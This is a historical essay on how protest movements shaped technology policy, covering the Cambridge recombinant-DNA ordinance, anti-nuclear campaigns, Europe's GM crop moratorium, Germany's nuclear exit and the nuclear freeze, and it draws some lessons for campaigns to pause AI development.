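The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and he chose nine residents. In a memo of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976), he said he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists, because they were the people in dispute and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

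None of the board's members did research in the field. They included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked as a hospital secretary, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a former councillor, and a businessman who had once been mayor. Two were physicians, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases. The ninth was Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University who was sympathetic to Science for the People. The city's health commissioner chaired the board at first, but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

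Sullivan asked the board to decide only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could demand reports from the universities' safety committees, inspect laboratory plans and, with his approval, hire consultants. According to Park and Thacher, it met for more than four months, in open and closed sessions, and heard 75 hours of testimony. The witnesses included NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The board members questioned experts on each side and tried to work out where the experts disagreed and why.

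Krimsky wrote afterwards that many assurances of safety did not rest on hard data. Scientists had argued by analogy or from evolutionary theory, or had drawn broad conclusions from a few tests under ideal conditions. Scheffler reports that the board, which saw itself as a kind of citizens' court, wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". The board did not apply that standard literally, since no new line of research could have met it.

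The board reported to the council on 5 January 1977, recommending that P3 research proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions. It also asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could look for diseases that took years to appear. The members accepted that the wider ethics of genetic engineering lay outside their task, but said that taking such risks required the consent of "an informed citizenry".

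The council turned the local recommendations into law on 7 February. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) dealt with several ways in which an accident might happen:

| Possible failure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Careless technique | A written manual and compulsory training |
| Bacteria surviving outside the laboratory | Weakened, NIH-certified strains for all P3 work; no experiments that needed stricter containment |
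| Bacteria resistant to treatment | Tests for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics |
| Infected workers | Monitoring of workers, including their gut bacteria where possible; reports of unusual illnesses |
| Spread by pests | P2 and P3 premises effectively free of rodents and insects |
| Universities judging their own safety | A technician and an outside resident on each university's committee; a city committee to oversee them all |

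Violations could bring a fine of $200 a day and the closure of the laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the ordinance passed 9–0, and that even Vellucci, who had fought unsuccessfully for a complete ban, voted for it.

### Congress and the falling estimates of danger

The dispute helped bring gene-splicing research before Congress. Some scientists and drug companies that had opposed any law began to support a federal one, because it might prevent other towns from copying Cambridge. In March 1977 a federal committee recommended that national rules override local ones. But Senator Edward Kennedy's bill let communities set stricter rules, which made it much less appealing to these supporters. It would also have let federal inspectors seize or destroy dangerous organisms. A bill from Representative Rogers would have left most enforcement to local safety committees,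 with a third of their members from outside the institution. Congress considered more than a dozen bills between 1976 and 1978 and passed none of them.

By then many biologists were lobbying against legislation. At a conference in June 1977, most of the molecular biologists present said publicly that earlier warnings, including their own, had been exaggerated. Watson came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any law, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

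The scientists had new evidence as well as an interest in the outcome. Nearly all specialists in infectious disease came to agree that K12, the strain of E. coli most laboratories used, could not settle in a healthy gut, and that a little foreign DNA would not make it infectious. In tests, altered bacteria survived less well than ordinary ones unless the conditions favoured them. There were also signs that bacteria might pick up foreign genes in nature, so the new combinations were perhaps less new than they had seemed.

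The historian Charles Weiner, who was recording the controversy as it happened, distrusted biologists who called their earlier worry political and their later lack of worry scientific. His criticism of their rhetoric was fair, but experts in infectious disease had less to gain from cloning genes than molecular biologists did. The rules probably don't explain why no epidemic came. Researchers at the University of California broke them during the race to clone the insulin gene, and Park and Thacher cite a report that another laboratory often ignored them. NIH held a meeting in December 1977 to consider relaxing the guidelines, and had relaxed them by the time Harvard finished its P3 laboratory. Ptashne could then do his experiments in an ordinary laboratory, and nobody ever used the new one for P3 work.

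### A competent check or a costly alarm

Admirers of the Cambridge board say that ordinary citizens mastered a technical dispute and reached a sensible decision. Climate campaigners have since asked for citizens' assemblies, hoping for similar results. The admirers' view depends on judging a decision by what people could have known when they made it. The board did well by that standard. The Harvard Crimson reported that Wald, who opposed the research, and Meselson, who supported it, were both impressed.

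Rae Goodell, a communication scholar who interviewed many of those involved, doubted in 1979 that the board had changed much. She noted that Cambridge already used citizens' committees, and that the same scientists dominated the argument after it moved to City Hall. Harvard went ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and without the dispute it would probably have gone ahead under the guidelines alone. The board's clearest effect was on who oversaw the research, but that oversight was fragile. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance, and by the next spring the city committee had lost too many members to function. This would have been a serious failure if the danger had been as great as Vellucci said.

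Many biologists thought the alarm only harmed research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the ordinance banned work that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard researchers had to borrow space at MIT, in New York or further away. This set them back in a competitive field, but the restrictions affected a small part of the research in one city. Some of the delay would have happened anyway because Harvard had not built its laboratory.

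Calling the episode a false alarm also assumes that people should have known in 1976 that the risk was tiny. If the alarm was a mistake, Berg and his colleagues made it first. They did not know in 1974 that the risk was tiny, and much of the reassuring evidence came later.

The ordinance may have helped the industry that followed. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge to its neighbours because the battle there "has been fought". The council restored and revised the rules in 1981. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area with their own regulations by 2024, and he argues that companies and their lenders valued rules that would not suddenly change. But Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the industry grew quickly in California under looser rules, so the ordinance probably helped the companies but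 was not the reason they came.

One city could do little about an epidemic, and neither reading gives this much weight. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's safety committee, had said in 1976 that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to play down the special danger to Cambridge, but his remark also implied that a ban there would not protect the city from an organism that escaped elsewhere. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, feared that the city's rules would delay his work, so he took his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in England.

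## Protest against nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Companies need government permission to build nuclear power stations, and from the early 1970s protesters in many Western democracies tried to make their governments refuse it. The protesters used similar arguments in each country, and often the same laughing sun badge, but the outcomes differed. By 1988 France got 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while Denmark got none. A decade later, genetically modified crops divided Europe from the United States in a similar way. The two disputes are a good test of how much a movement's success depends on the kind of government it faces.

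### Kitschelt's comparison

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt gave the best-known explanation of why anti-nuclear movements differed between countries. His *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Similar kinds of people joined the movement in each country, and in the early years they faced similar alliances of industry and officials, so he looked to the countries' political systems for the cause.

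His two dimensions were how open a system is to outside demands, through parties, legislatures, hearings and the like, and how well the government can carry out its chosen policies. Protesters have reason to use official channels in an open system and are more likely to confront the authorities in a closed one. A government with a strong capacity to act can push through a nuclear programme or a reform. A weak one can do neither easily, so opponents who cannot change its policy may still obstruct it.

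| | Open to outside demands | Closed to outside demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong capacity to carry out policy** | Sweden: protesters work mainly through official channels, gain better access and see substantial changes in policy | France: protesters mainly confront the authorities, gain little access and see limited reform from above |
| **Weak capacity to carry out policy** | United States: protesters work mainly through official channels and gain better access, but policy tends towards stalemate | West Germany: protesters do both and gain little access, and policy tends towards stalemate |

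Kitschelt also expected strong pressure on the political system itself in the two closed countries, for instance from new parties.

His best evidence is how long power stations took to build. By 1984, plants originally due between 1976 and 1980 were an average of 86 months late in the United States and 56 in West Germany, but only 26 in Sweden and 16 in France. Delays were therefore shorter in countries with more capacity to carry out policy, as he predicted, and had little to do with how open their political systems were. Part of the American delay came from new safety requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which would have slowed construction under any system of government.

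### Four disputes

The French government announced a very ambitious nuclear programme in 1974, after the oil crisis. Opponents focused on Creys-Malville, the site of a fast breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more fuel than it uses. Kolb reports in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* that some 20,000 people joined the first major demonstration there in July 1976. Between 40,000 and 60,000 came a year later. Protesters and police fought, and one demonstrator died. The movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered.

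France had no atomic energy law, only regulations and decrees, so opponents of nuclear power could challenge little in court except mistakes in the licensing procedure. They sued over more than fourteen planned stations between 1975 and 1981, and the courts generally dismissed the suits or ruled against them. In 1981 the new Socialist government cancelled a station at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance had been persistent, but it kept nearly all the rest of the programme.

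The West German movement had its breakthrough at Wyhl, a village near the French border. In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned power station. The police removed them, but several thousand returned within days and held the site for most of the year. French protesters, whose movement was stronger at the time, took part. Meanwhile an administrative court in Freiburg withdrew the order that had let construction go ahead while opponents challenged the permit, because it did not believe a delay would cause a power shortage. The contractor, the state government and the protesters eventually agreed on a moratorium, and the station was never built.

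Kitschelt expected this combination of trespass and litigation in West Germany. In 1977, courts suspended work at Brokdorf and three other sites. The Brokdorf judges asked how they could determine the public interest when politicians had not agreed on it. Most such victories were temporary, and Kitschelt could not find a case in West Germany or the United States in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a licence. But delay was expensive. According to a study that Kolb cites, German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and would have cost 6.1 without court orders and changes in safety requirements. After the oil crisis, demand for electricity also grew more slowly than planners had forecast, so a station that opponents delayed long enough might no longer be needed.

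In the United States, opponents of a planned nuclear station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, first fought it in licensing hearings. Some then formed the Clamshell Alliance and took Wyhl as their model. About 2,000 people occupied the site at the end of April 1977, and police arrested 1,414 of them. Many refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks. The owners abandoned one of the two reactors, and the other began commercial operation only in 1990, after the main owner had gone bankrupt. Kitschelt expected American protesters to work mainly through official channels, but the occupation was a confrontation. The costly delay and the abandonment of one reactor fit his theory better.

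Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980. All three options on the ballot involved giving it up eventually. The first two allowed twelve reactors and a gradual phase-out, and received 18.9% and 39.1% of the vote. The third, which would have closed the six reactors then running within ten years, received 38.7%. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. The referendum had allowed opponents to put their case to the whole country, and few of them needed to resort to occupations.

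### What the theory explains badly

Sweden also fits Kitschelt's theory poorly, because a government that is able to carry out its decisions may still abandon them. He expected the most substantial change from open political systems with a strong capacity to act, but the immediate result of the Swedish referendum was permission to double the number of reactors. Ten were still running in 2010, when parliament voted to allow replacements.

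Researchers disagree on how to classify the four countries. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, objects that Kitschelt combined a country's formal institutions with the current balance of power among parties and other groups. Kriesi thinks West Germany was fairly open if only the institutions count, because its federal states and strong courts gave outsiders many ways in. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* also counts German courts and federalism among the official channels that opponents used to delay nuclear expansion. Kriesi attributes the harsher side of German politics to the elite's old habit of excluding challengers. Sweden, in contrast, was centralised and had almost no regional points of access. The comparison can't establish much about openness when two of the four classifications are in dispute.

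Kolb tested the theory on eighteen countries, estimating for each the share of planned or existing reactors that opponents had prevented or closed before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Openness made no significant difference across the whole group. The most successful movements were in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which all had rather closed institutions. Four of these five countries had never started a nuclear programme, so their governments had little money or prestige to lose by dropping the idea. When Kolb removed those four, openness did matter among the other fourteen. This suggests that access to courts and referendums helps a movement most once a government is committed to a technology and opponents can only obstruct it.

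The strongest factor in both groups was conflict among politicians. The size and intensity of the protests had no significant effect. In 1978, Austria's government held a referendum on opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, expecting to win. Voters rejected it by 50.47% to 49.53%, and Kolb thinks they would have approved it if most leaders of the conservative opposition had not publicly opposed it. Kolb's sample was small, he scored each country himself, and several of his factors tend to occur together. Still, his findings agree with Meyer's view that nuclear protest does best when elites are divided. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a more recent comparison, also concludes that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

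In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), Koopmans and Duyvendak ask whether the public persuaded governments or governments persuaded the public. The last two columns of the table below show the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear power worthwhile.

| | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share, 1988 | Anti-nuclear lead, 1978 | Anti-nuclear lead, 1987 |
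|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 70% | +2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | +12 | +6 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 | +10 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | +11 | +19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | +1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | +26 | +27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | +46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | +49 |

(The Swiss opinion figures are from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

In 1978 the French were more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes or Italians were. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people mostly adjusted their opinions to what their governments had done, accepting nuclear power where it seemed inevitable and rejecting it where the programme had stalled. That is plausible for France but less convincing for Italy, which closed its reactors only after Chernobyl and a referendum in November 1987, so opinion there may well have changed first. The table also cannot show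 how much of each reduction protest caused. Britain's programme shrank mainly because of problems inside the industry, and the British movement was very weak.

Chernobyl was close to a natural experiment, because it gave every movement the same evidence at the same time. Protest surged in West Germany, where 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf less than a month before the accident. In the Netherlands, only a few dozen people came to the rallies, because the government had quickly postponed its decision on two new power stations. Official advice also differed between countries. In Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, children had to stay off the grass and lettuces were left in the ground, while French officials across the bridge declared very similar lettuces harmless. The German federal government also tried to reassure people, but it could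 not stop state and local authorities from closing playgrounds.

Fixed institutions can explain why the same accident had different effects in two countries, but not why one country changes its policy from one decade to the next. They also do not fully explain what protesters do. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a comparison of the American, French and West German movements, calls the idea of a political opportunity structure too simplistic to explain the variety of groups and tactics. Kitschelt's theory explains who can delay a large project much better than it explains who will get one cancelled.

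### Europe's moratorium on modified crops

Scientists produced the first genetically modified plants in the early 1980s, using methods developed from the ones that had alarmed people in Cambridge. Environmental groups soon questioned the plants' safety, but few Europeans had heard of the technology, and there were almost no European rules about it until 1990.

In March 1996 British ministers announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Genetically modified American soya began arriving in European ports later that year. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Press coverage of modified crops grew and became more hostile, although neither BSE nor Dolly had anything to do with them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops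 rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Activists had been making their case for a decade by then, which suggests that the way they framed the issue was not enough until other events had made people distrust official statements about food.

Campaigners pressured shops as well as governments. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets at supermarkets, and in March 1998 the British chain Iceland stopped using genetically modified ingredients. Other large European supermarkets and manufacturers had done the same by the spring of 1999. Their decisions probably reinforced the political change rather than starting it, because some governments had already banned particular crops in 1997.

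Other activists destroyed crops in the field, often secretly, mainly to make trials too expensive to run and secondarily for publicity. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, since companies had little reason to test crops they could not get approved. Courts were sometimes lenient. In 2000 a jury in Norwich acquitted 28 Greenpeace volunteers who had cut down modified maize and argued that they were protecting neighbouring crops from its pollen. The law on criminal damage let them present this defence to the jury, whereas the judge at the Wethersfield trial had excluded the defendants' evidence about nuclear war.

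The halt in approvals did not require a new law. The European Union approved each crop for the whole Union, and a proposal needed 62 of the member governments' 87 votes. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Together they had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to block a proposal. The European Commission could have approved crops when ministers deadlocked, as it had with a modified maize in 1997, but it no longer tried. Green parties were in office in several countries, and campaigners had to win over only a few governments to stop approvals across the Union.

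National bans also gave the industry a reason to accept common European rules, just as the Cambridge ordinance had led some drug companies to favour a federal law. The European Union adopted new rules on labelling and tracing in 2003, and the moratorium ended in May 2004 when the Commission approved imports of a genetically modified sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium on approvals had existed in Europe, although no European law had declared one, and that it had caused "undue delay". The panel also ruled against bans in six EU countries because they were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe. The ruling came too late to make much difference, and farmers had little interest in planting crops that shops would not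 sell. Europe grew roughly 100,000 hectares of modified crops in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

In Kitschelt's terms, the European Union was open to objections and had a weak capacity to overrule them, so he would have predicted stalemate. The United States fits less well, because he classed it as open on the basis of its nuclear disputes, but protesters found it hard to influence the federal agencies that made decisions on modified crops. A country's openness can evidently differ between technologies. Kitschelt warned that his measure of governments' capacity would not apply to every area of policy.

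### The lessons drawn for AI

*Efficacy of AI Activism* examines the dispute over genetically modified crops in much greater depth. It draws on 70 to 80 hours of reading about the dispute's history and a survey of six expert historians, carried out during a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance, a research programme. The case was chosen because the crops, like AI in 2023, had powerful companies behind them and had caused no obvious disaster. The aim was to learn whether protest could bring about a US-led pause in AI development within about five years.

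He concluded that this would be difficult, mainly because AI protesters had no allies in power comparable to Europe's Green ministers. The crop campaign also gave him some grounds for optimism, because it had beaten a rich industry without mass marches, using small and odd protests such as occupying the offices of the seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes. It had also benefited from events other than accidents with the technology. He therefore advised AI campaigners to talk about injustice and name the companies responsible, instead of quoting probabilities of extinction, and to seek allies among artists whose work AI companies had used. He advised against sabotaging the supply of computer chips, which he expected to put off potential supporters and provoke a severe response from governments. He was more open to disrupting prominent AI events, though he found the research on disruption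 mixed.

The history is better supported than the advice. He spent only ten more hours on research about social movements and said he was less confident of the lessons for AI. He also studied only one campaign, which succeeded. Without a comparable campaign that failed, it's hard to tell which features mattered, and a movement could talk about injustice, find allies and still lose.

His own account of the moratorium also weakens the comparison. Five governments could stop modified crops across Europe, but he doubted that American states could do the same to AI, because a company facing strict rules in California could move to Texas. A ban on using a model is also hard to enforce. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400%. Some of his other comparisons are now out of date. When OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, he judged that AI companies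 were probably spending no more on lobbying than biotechnology firms had in the 1990s.

### Germany's nuclear exit and its costs

A movement that stops one technology may leave people relying on something worse. Critics most often cite Germany's decision to give up nuclear power as an example.

Germany took decades to decide to give up nuclear power. The German Greens grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, and their rise is the kind of pressure on the party system that Kitschelt expected in a closed country. They entered the federal government in 1998 and helped pass a law to close the reactors gradually. A later government under Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but she reversed course after the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 and shut almost half of the reactors at once. That same month, an election in Baden-Württemberg, the state where the people of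 Wyhl had occupied their building site, led to the first Green state premier. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the reactor closures after Fukushima. They used hourly power plant records and machine learning to work out how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal-fired power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile.

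In an earlier version of the research, a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from 1,100 additional deaths annually. Many people know this version because commentators took it up at once. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, used it to say that the closures had killed thousands of people. The journal article's lower range makes the total less certain, but even €3 billion a year is a large cost.

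Defenders of the exit usually reply that renewable power grew by more than nuclear power shrank, and that Germany burned less coal at the end of the 2010s than at the beginning. Both points are true, but Germany could have burned even less coal if it had kept the reactors and still built the wind farms. A better reply is that it might have built fewer wind farms if it had kept the reactors. Supporters of renewable energy have long argued that cheap power from old reactors discourages investment in wind and solar. Hourly records can show which plants ran harder when a reactor closed, but they are much less useful for estimating what companies would have built over ten years.

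Some people also reject the comparison between average costs because they would accept a steady and fairly predictable number of deaths from pollution to avoid a small chance of having to evacuate a region for decades. Jarvis and colleagues counted accident risks and waste costs, and even the working paper's largest estimates of what the exit saved on these were far below $12 billion. Someone who still prefers the exit has to give disasters more weight than their average cost. This might be reasonable for a danger that could permanently end civilisation, which a reactor accident could not do.

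Protesters are only partly responsible for these costs. If they raised the chance of the exit by 10 to 30 percentage points, the estimate quoted at the start of this history, their expected share is between €0.3 billion and €2.4 billion a year. Germany also chose the order in which it closed its plants. Its 2020 coal law allows some coal-fired stations to run until 2038. Closing those first would have prevented many of the deaths, but would have meant keeping the reactors for some years longer.

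## The nuclear freeze and the protests against missiles in Europe, 1979–1987

Few people protested against nuclear weapons for most of the 1970s, when the superpowers were signing arms agreements and many opponents of nuclear technology were campaigning against power stations. The protests revived when the agreements stopped. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range weapons, stalled in the US Senate, and President Carter pushed for the MX, a missile with ten warheads. In response, an American movement called for both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, and a European movement tried to keep the new missiles out.

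### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, often spoke to peace groups, several of which wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. In December 1979 she told a national meeting of activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop, as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral," she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. She published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980.

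Randall Forsberg's proposed freeze would have stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from testing, producing and deploying nuclear warheads, missiles and new nuclear bombers, and from making more uranium or plutonium for weapons. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, each side could repair its existing weapons or replace them with others of the same type, but could not improve them. The two countries would then negotiate reductions.

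A freeze was easier to support than disarmament because people had only to agree that their country had enough nuclear weapons, not that it would be safer without them. It also avoided the problem that had defeated the talks of 1946, since neither side had to give anything up first. Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, since the Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles but the United States had more warheads. Pacifists could support a freeze as a first step towards abolition, and believers in deterrence could support it as a way to keep deterrence stable. Campaigners against advanced AI have since demanded a similar mutual halt.

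The technical case for a freeze concerned weapons accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. A country that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them as soon as its radar shows an attack, and a false alarm could then start a war. The physicists Feiveson and von Hippel (1983), in *The Nuclear Freeze*, quoted a warning from the Carter administration that the Soviet Union might respond to new American weapons in this way. A ban on missile tests would have made such weapons hard to develop, and would gradually have made both sides less confident in the ones they had.

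Reagan's officials opposed the freeze because, they said, the Soviet Union was ahead and a freeze would make American inferiority permanent. Other critics thought the two sides were equal but did not want to preserve weapons that were vulnerable to attack, especially as the freeze would not have limited Soviet defences against bombers and submarines. It was also unclear whether each side could check that the other was complying. Satellites could watch missile sites, but an arms control specialist quoted by the Texas Observer (1982) doubted that anyone could verify a halt to warhead production. Negotiators would also have had to agree on where repair ended and improvement began, and on what to do about aircraft that could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze a "false answer" to real problems. Forsberg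 had replies to many of these points, but the campaign never produced an authoritative detailed version of the proposal, which was simple partly because it left the hard questions for later.

### From town meetings to Central Park

The *Call* attracted little attention at first. In western Massachusetts, Randy Kehler, a Quaker who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft, had already begun collecting signatures to put a freeze on the ballot in November 1980. The freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. The historian Henry Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that also voted for Ronald Reagan.

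The movement then gained a great deal from Reagan's government, which began the largest peacetime military build-up in American history and included some officials who talked openly about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. The freeze proposal had attracted little attention in 1980 and had hardly changed since, which suggests that political opportunity mattered more than framing. But Forsberg's framing helped the campaign use that opportunity. Its leaders put the national office in St Louis instead of on the East Coast, and avoided anything that would make the freeze look like a radical cause. Supporters could help by raising a hand at a town meeting, a much smaller commitment than the Committee of 100 had asked of its volunteers.

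| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | 62 towns in western Massachusetts | 59 for a freeze |
| March 1982 | 180 town meetings in Vermont | 159 for a freeze |
| 5 August 1982 | House of Representatives | 204–202 against a freeze |
| September–November 1982 | Ten states | Nine for a freeze |
| 4 May 1983 | House of Representatives | 278–149 for a heavily amended freeze |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | 58–40 to set a freeze aside |

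On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, demonstrators marched through New York to Central Park. Most accounts put the crowd at nearly a million, although a photograph caption in Solomon (2023), *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation*, gives 750,000. It was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. Two days later, police arrested more than 1,600 people who had sat down outside the United Nations missions of the nuclear powers. The freeze campaign itself kept to lawful methods and delivered petitions with 2.3 million American signatures to the American and Soviet missions.

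Counts of that autumn's referendums differ. Wittner counts ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, and says the freeze lost in only three of these places. The National Academies count 28 state and local ballots in November, of which the freeze won 25. About a third of American voters could vote on a freeze, and Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, puts the vote in favor at more than 11 million. None of the results bound the federal government.

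Churches gave the campaign many of its members and much of its respectability. In November 1982, 276 Catholic bishops debated a letter that condemned the arms race and talk of "winnable" nuclear wars. They adopted the final version on 3 May 1983, the day before the House voted for a freeze. The evangelist Billy Graham supported the campaign, while Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, called the campaigners "freezeniks". A Gallup poll found that evangelicals supported a freeze by more than three to one. Reagan spoke at an evangelical convention in March 1983, partly to win evangelicals back, and in that speech he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

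The White House took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired an interagency group whose members travelled the country speaking against the freeze. In November 1982 Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped to start it. His best-known sources were two articles in *Reader's Digest*, and the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the movement.

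### What Congress did with the demand

Forsberg planned to persuade peace groups first, then large organisations and the general public, and only then to take the issue into elections. The campaign's strategy paper warned that entering national politics too early would do more harm than good. But politicians did not wait, and in March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution asking the superpowers to "decide when and how to achieve" a mutual and verifiable freeze. This wording was already vaguer than Forsberg's call for an immediate halt.

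Reagan supported a rival resolution that also promised a mutual and verifiable freeze, but only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. The House chose this version in August after heavy White House lobbying. If two members had changed sides, the original freeze resolution would have passed. Maar found a memo in which a White House aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could not win over much of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language".

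The resolution that the House passed in May 1983 was not binding and only set objectives for arms talks, which were to seek an immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze and then reductions. Opponents had added many amendments. The talks had to preserve "essential equivalence" between the two sides, protect a vigorous weapons research programme and make American forces more likely to survive an attack. The freeze would also end if reductions did not follow within a set period. Supporters and opponents both claimed victory. Less than three weeks later, the House released money to test the MX missile, and some members who had voted for the resolution also voted for the MX.

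The vote fits the account in *Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer, 1993). American government divides power among many institutions, so challengers can easily get a hearing in some of them, often without gaining control over policy. Meyer argues that this fragments, co-opts and dissipates movements. He divides the process into marginalization, depoliticization and institutionalization. Institutionalization is the easiest to see in the freeze, because a demand for an immediate halt became a resolution about the aims of negotiations, and the campaigners became lobbyists for it.

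In December 1983 the freeze campaign asked Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and missiles, as long as the Soviet Union also stopped. Members could not vote for both this and the MX missile, so the campaign lost some of its supporters in Congress. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states to Reagan, so many people who wanted a freeze evidently cared more about other issues.

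Maar also blames the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's March 1983 plan for a missile defence, which gave people frightened of nuclear war something else to hope for. Cortright, who led SANE in those years, thinks such accounts date the movement's end too early. Activists went on lobbying after 1984, and later persuaded Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests. They also helped to limit the MX missile. In December 1982, Congress had held up money for producing it for the first time. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. It credited the freeze movement, though many members of Congress also objected to where the missiles would be based.

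### Cruise, Pershing and Greenham Common

In late 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile that could reach Western Europe but not the mainland United States. It moved by road, so it was hard to destroy on the ground, and many in NATO saw it as a possible first-strike weapon. According to the Wilson Center, European governments doubted American assurances that existing forces were enough. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to prepare to deploy 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, while the United States would offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles.

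The Pershings could reach targets in the Soviet Union within minutes. Many Europeans concluded that the new weapons would make their countries the battlefield in a superpower war. In his 1980 essay *Protest and Survive*, the British historian E. P. Thompson called protest "the only realistic form of civil defense". He helped found European Nuclear Disarmament, which wanted both blocs to remove nuclear weapons from Europe and sought contact with independent activists in the East. This approach responded to a problem that had troubled Western campaigners since 1946, but police in the Soviet bloc kept these activists few and weak.

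At least a quarter of a million people marched in Bonn in October 1981, and similar crowds gathered in London, Rome and Amsterdam that autumn. Cortright calls the peace demonstrations of the early 1980s the largest in Europe's modern history. CND's national membership, which had fallen to a few thousand in the 1970s, grew to about 100,000.

The best-known protest began with a few dozen people, most of them women, who walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an American air base in Berkshire that was due to receive 96 cruise missiles. They arrived in September 1981, asked for a televised debate with the government and, when they did not get one, camped outside the fence. The camp soon became women-only. In December 1982 some 30,000 women linked hands around the nine-mile perimeter. On New Year's Day, 44 women climbed the fence and danced on the unfinished missile shelters. Most of those who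 appeared in court went to prison for a fortnight because, like Russell in 1961, they refused to promise to keep the peace.

The Greenham women also broke byelaws that made it an offence to enter the base without permission. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled the byelaws invalid because they interfered with local people's rights to graze animals on the common. The protesters' defence, which relied on the land's wartime history, was more successful than the Wethersfield defendants' argument about the danger of nuclear war.

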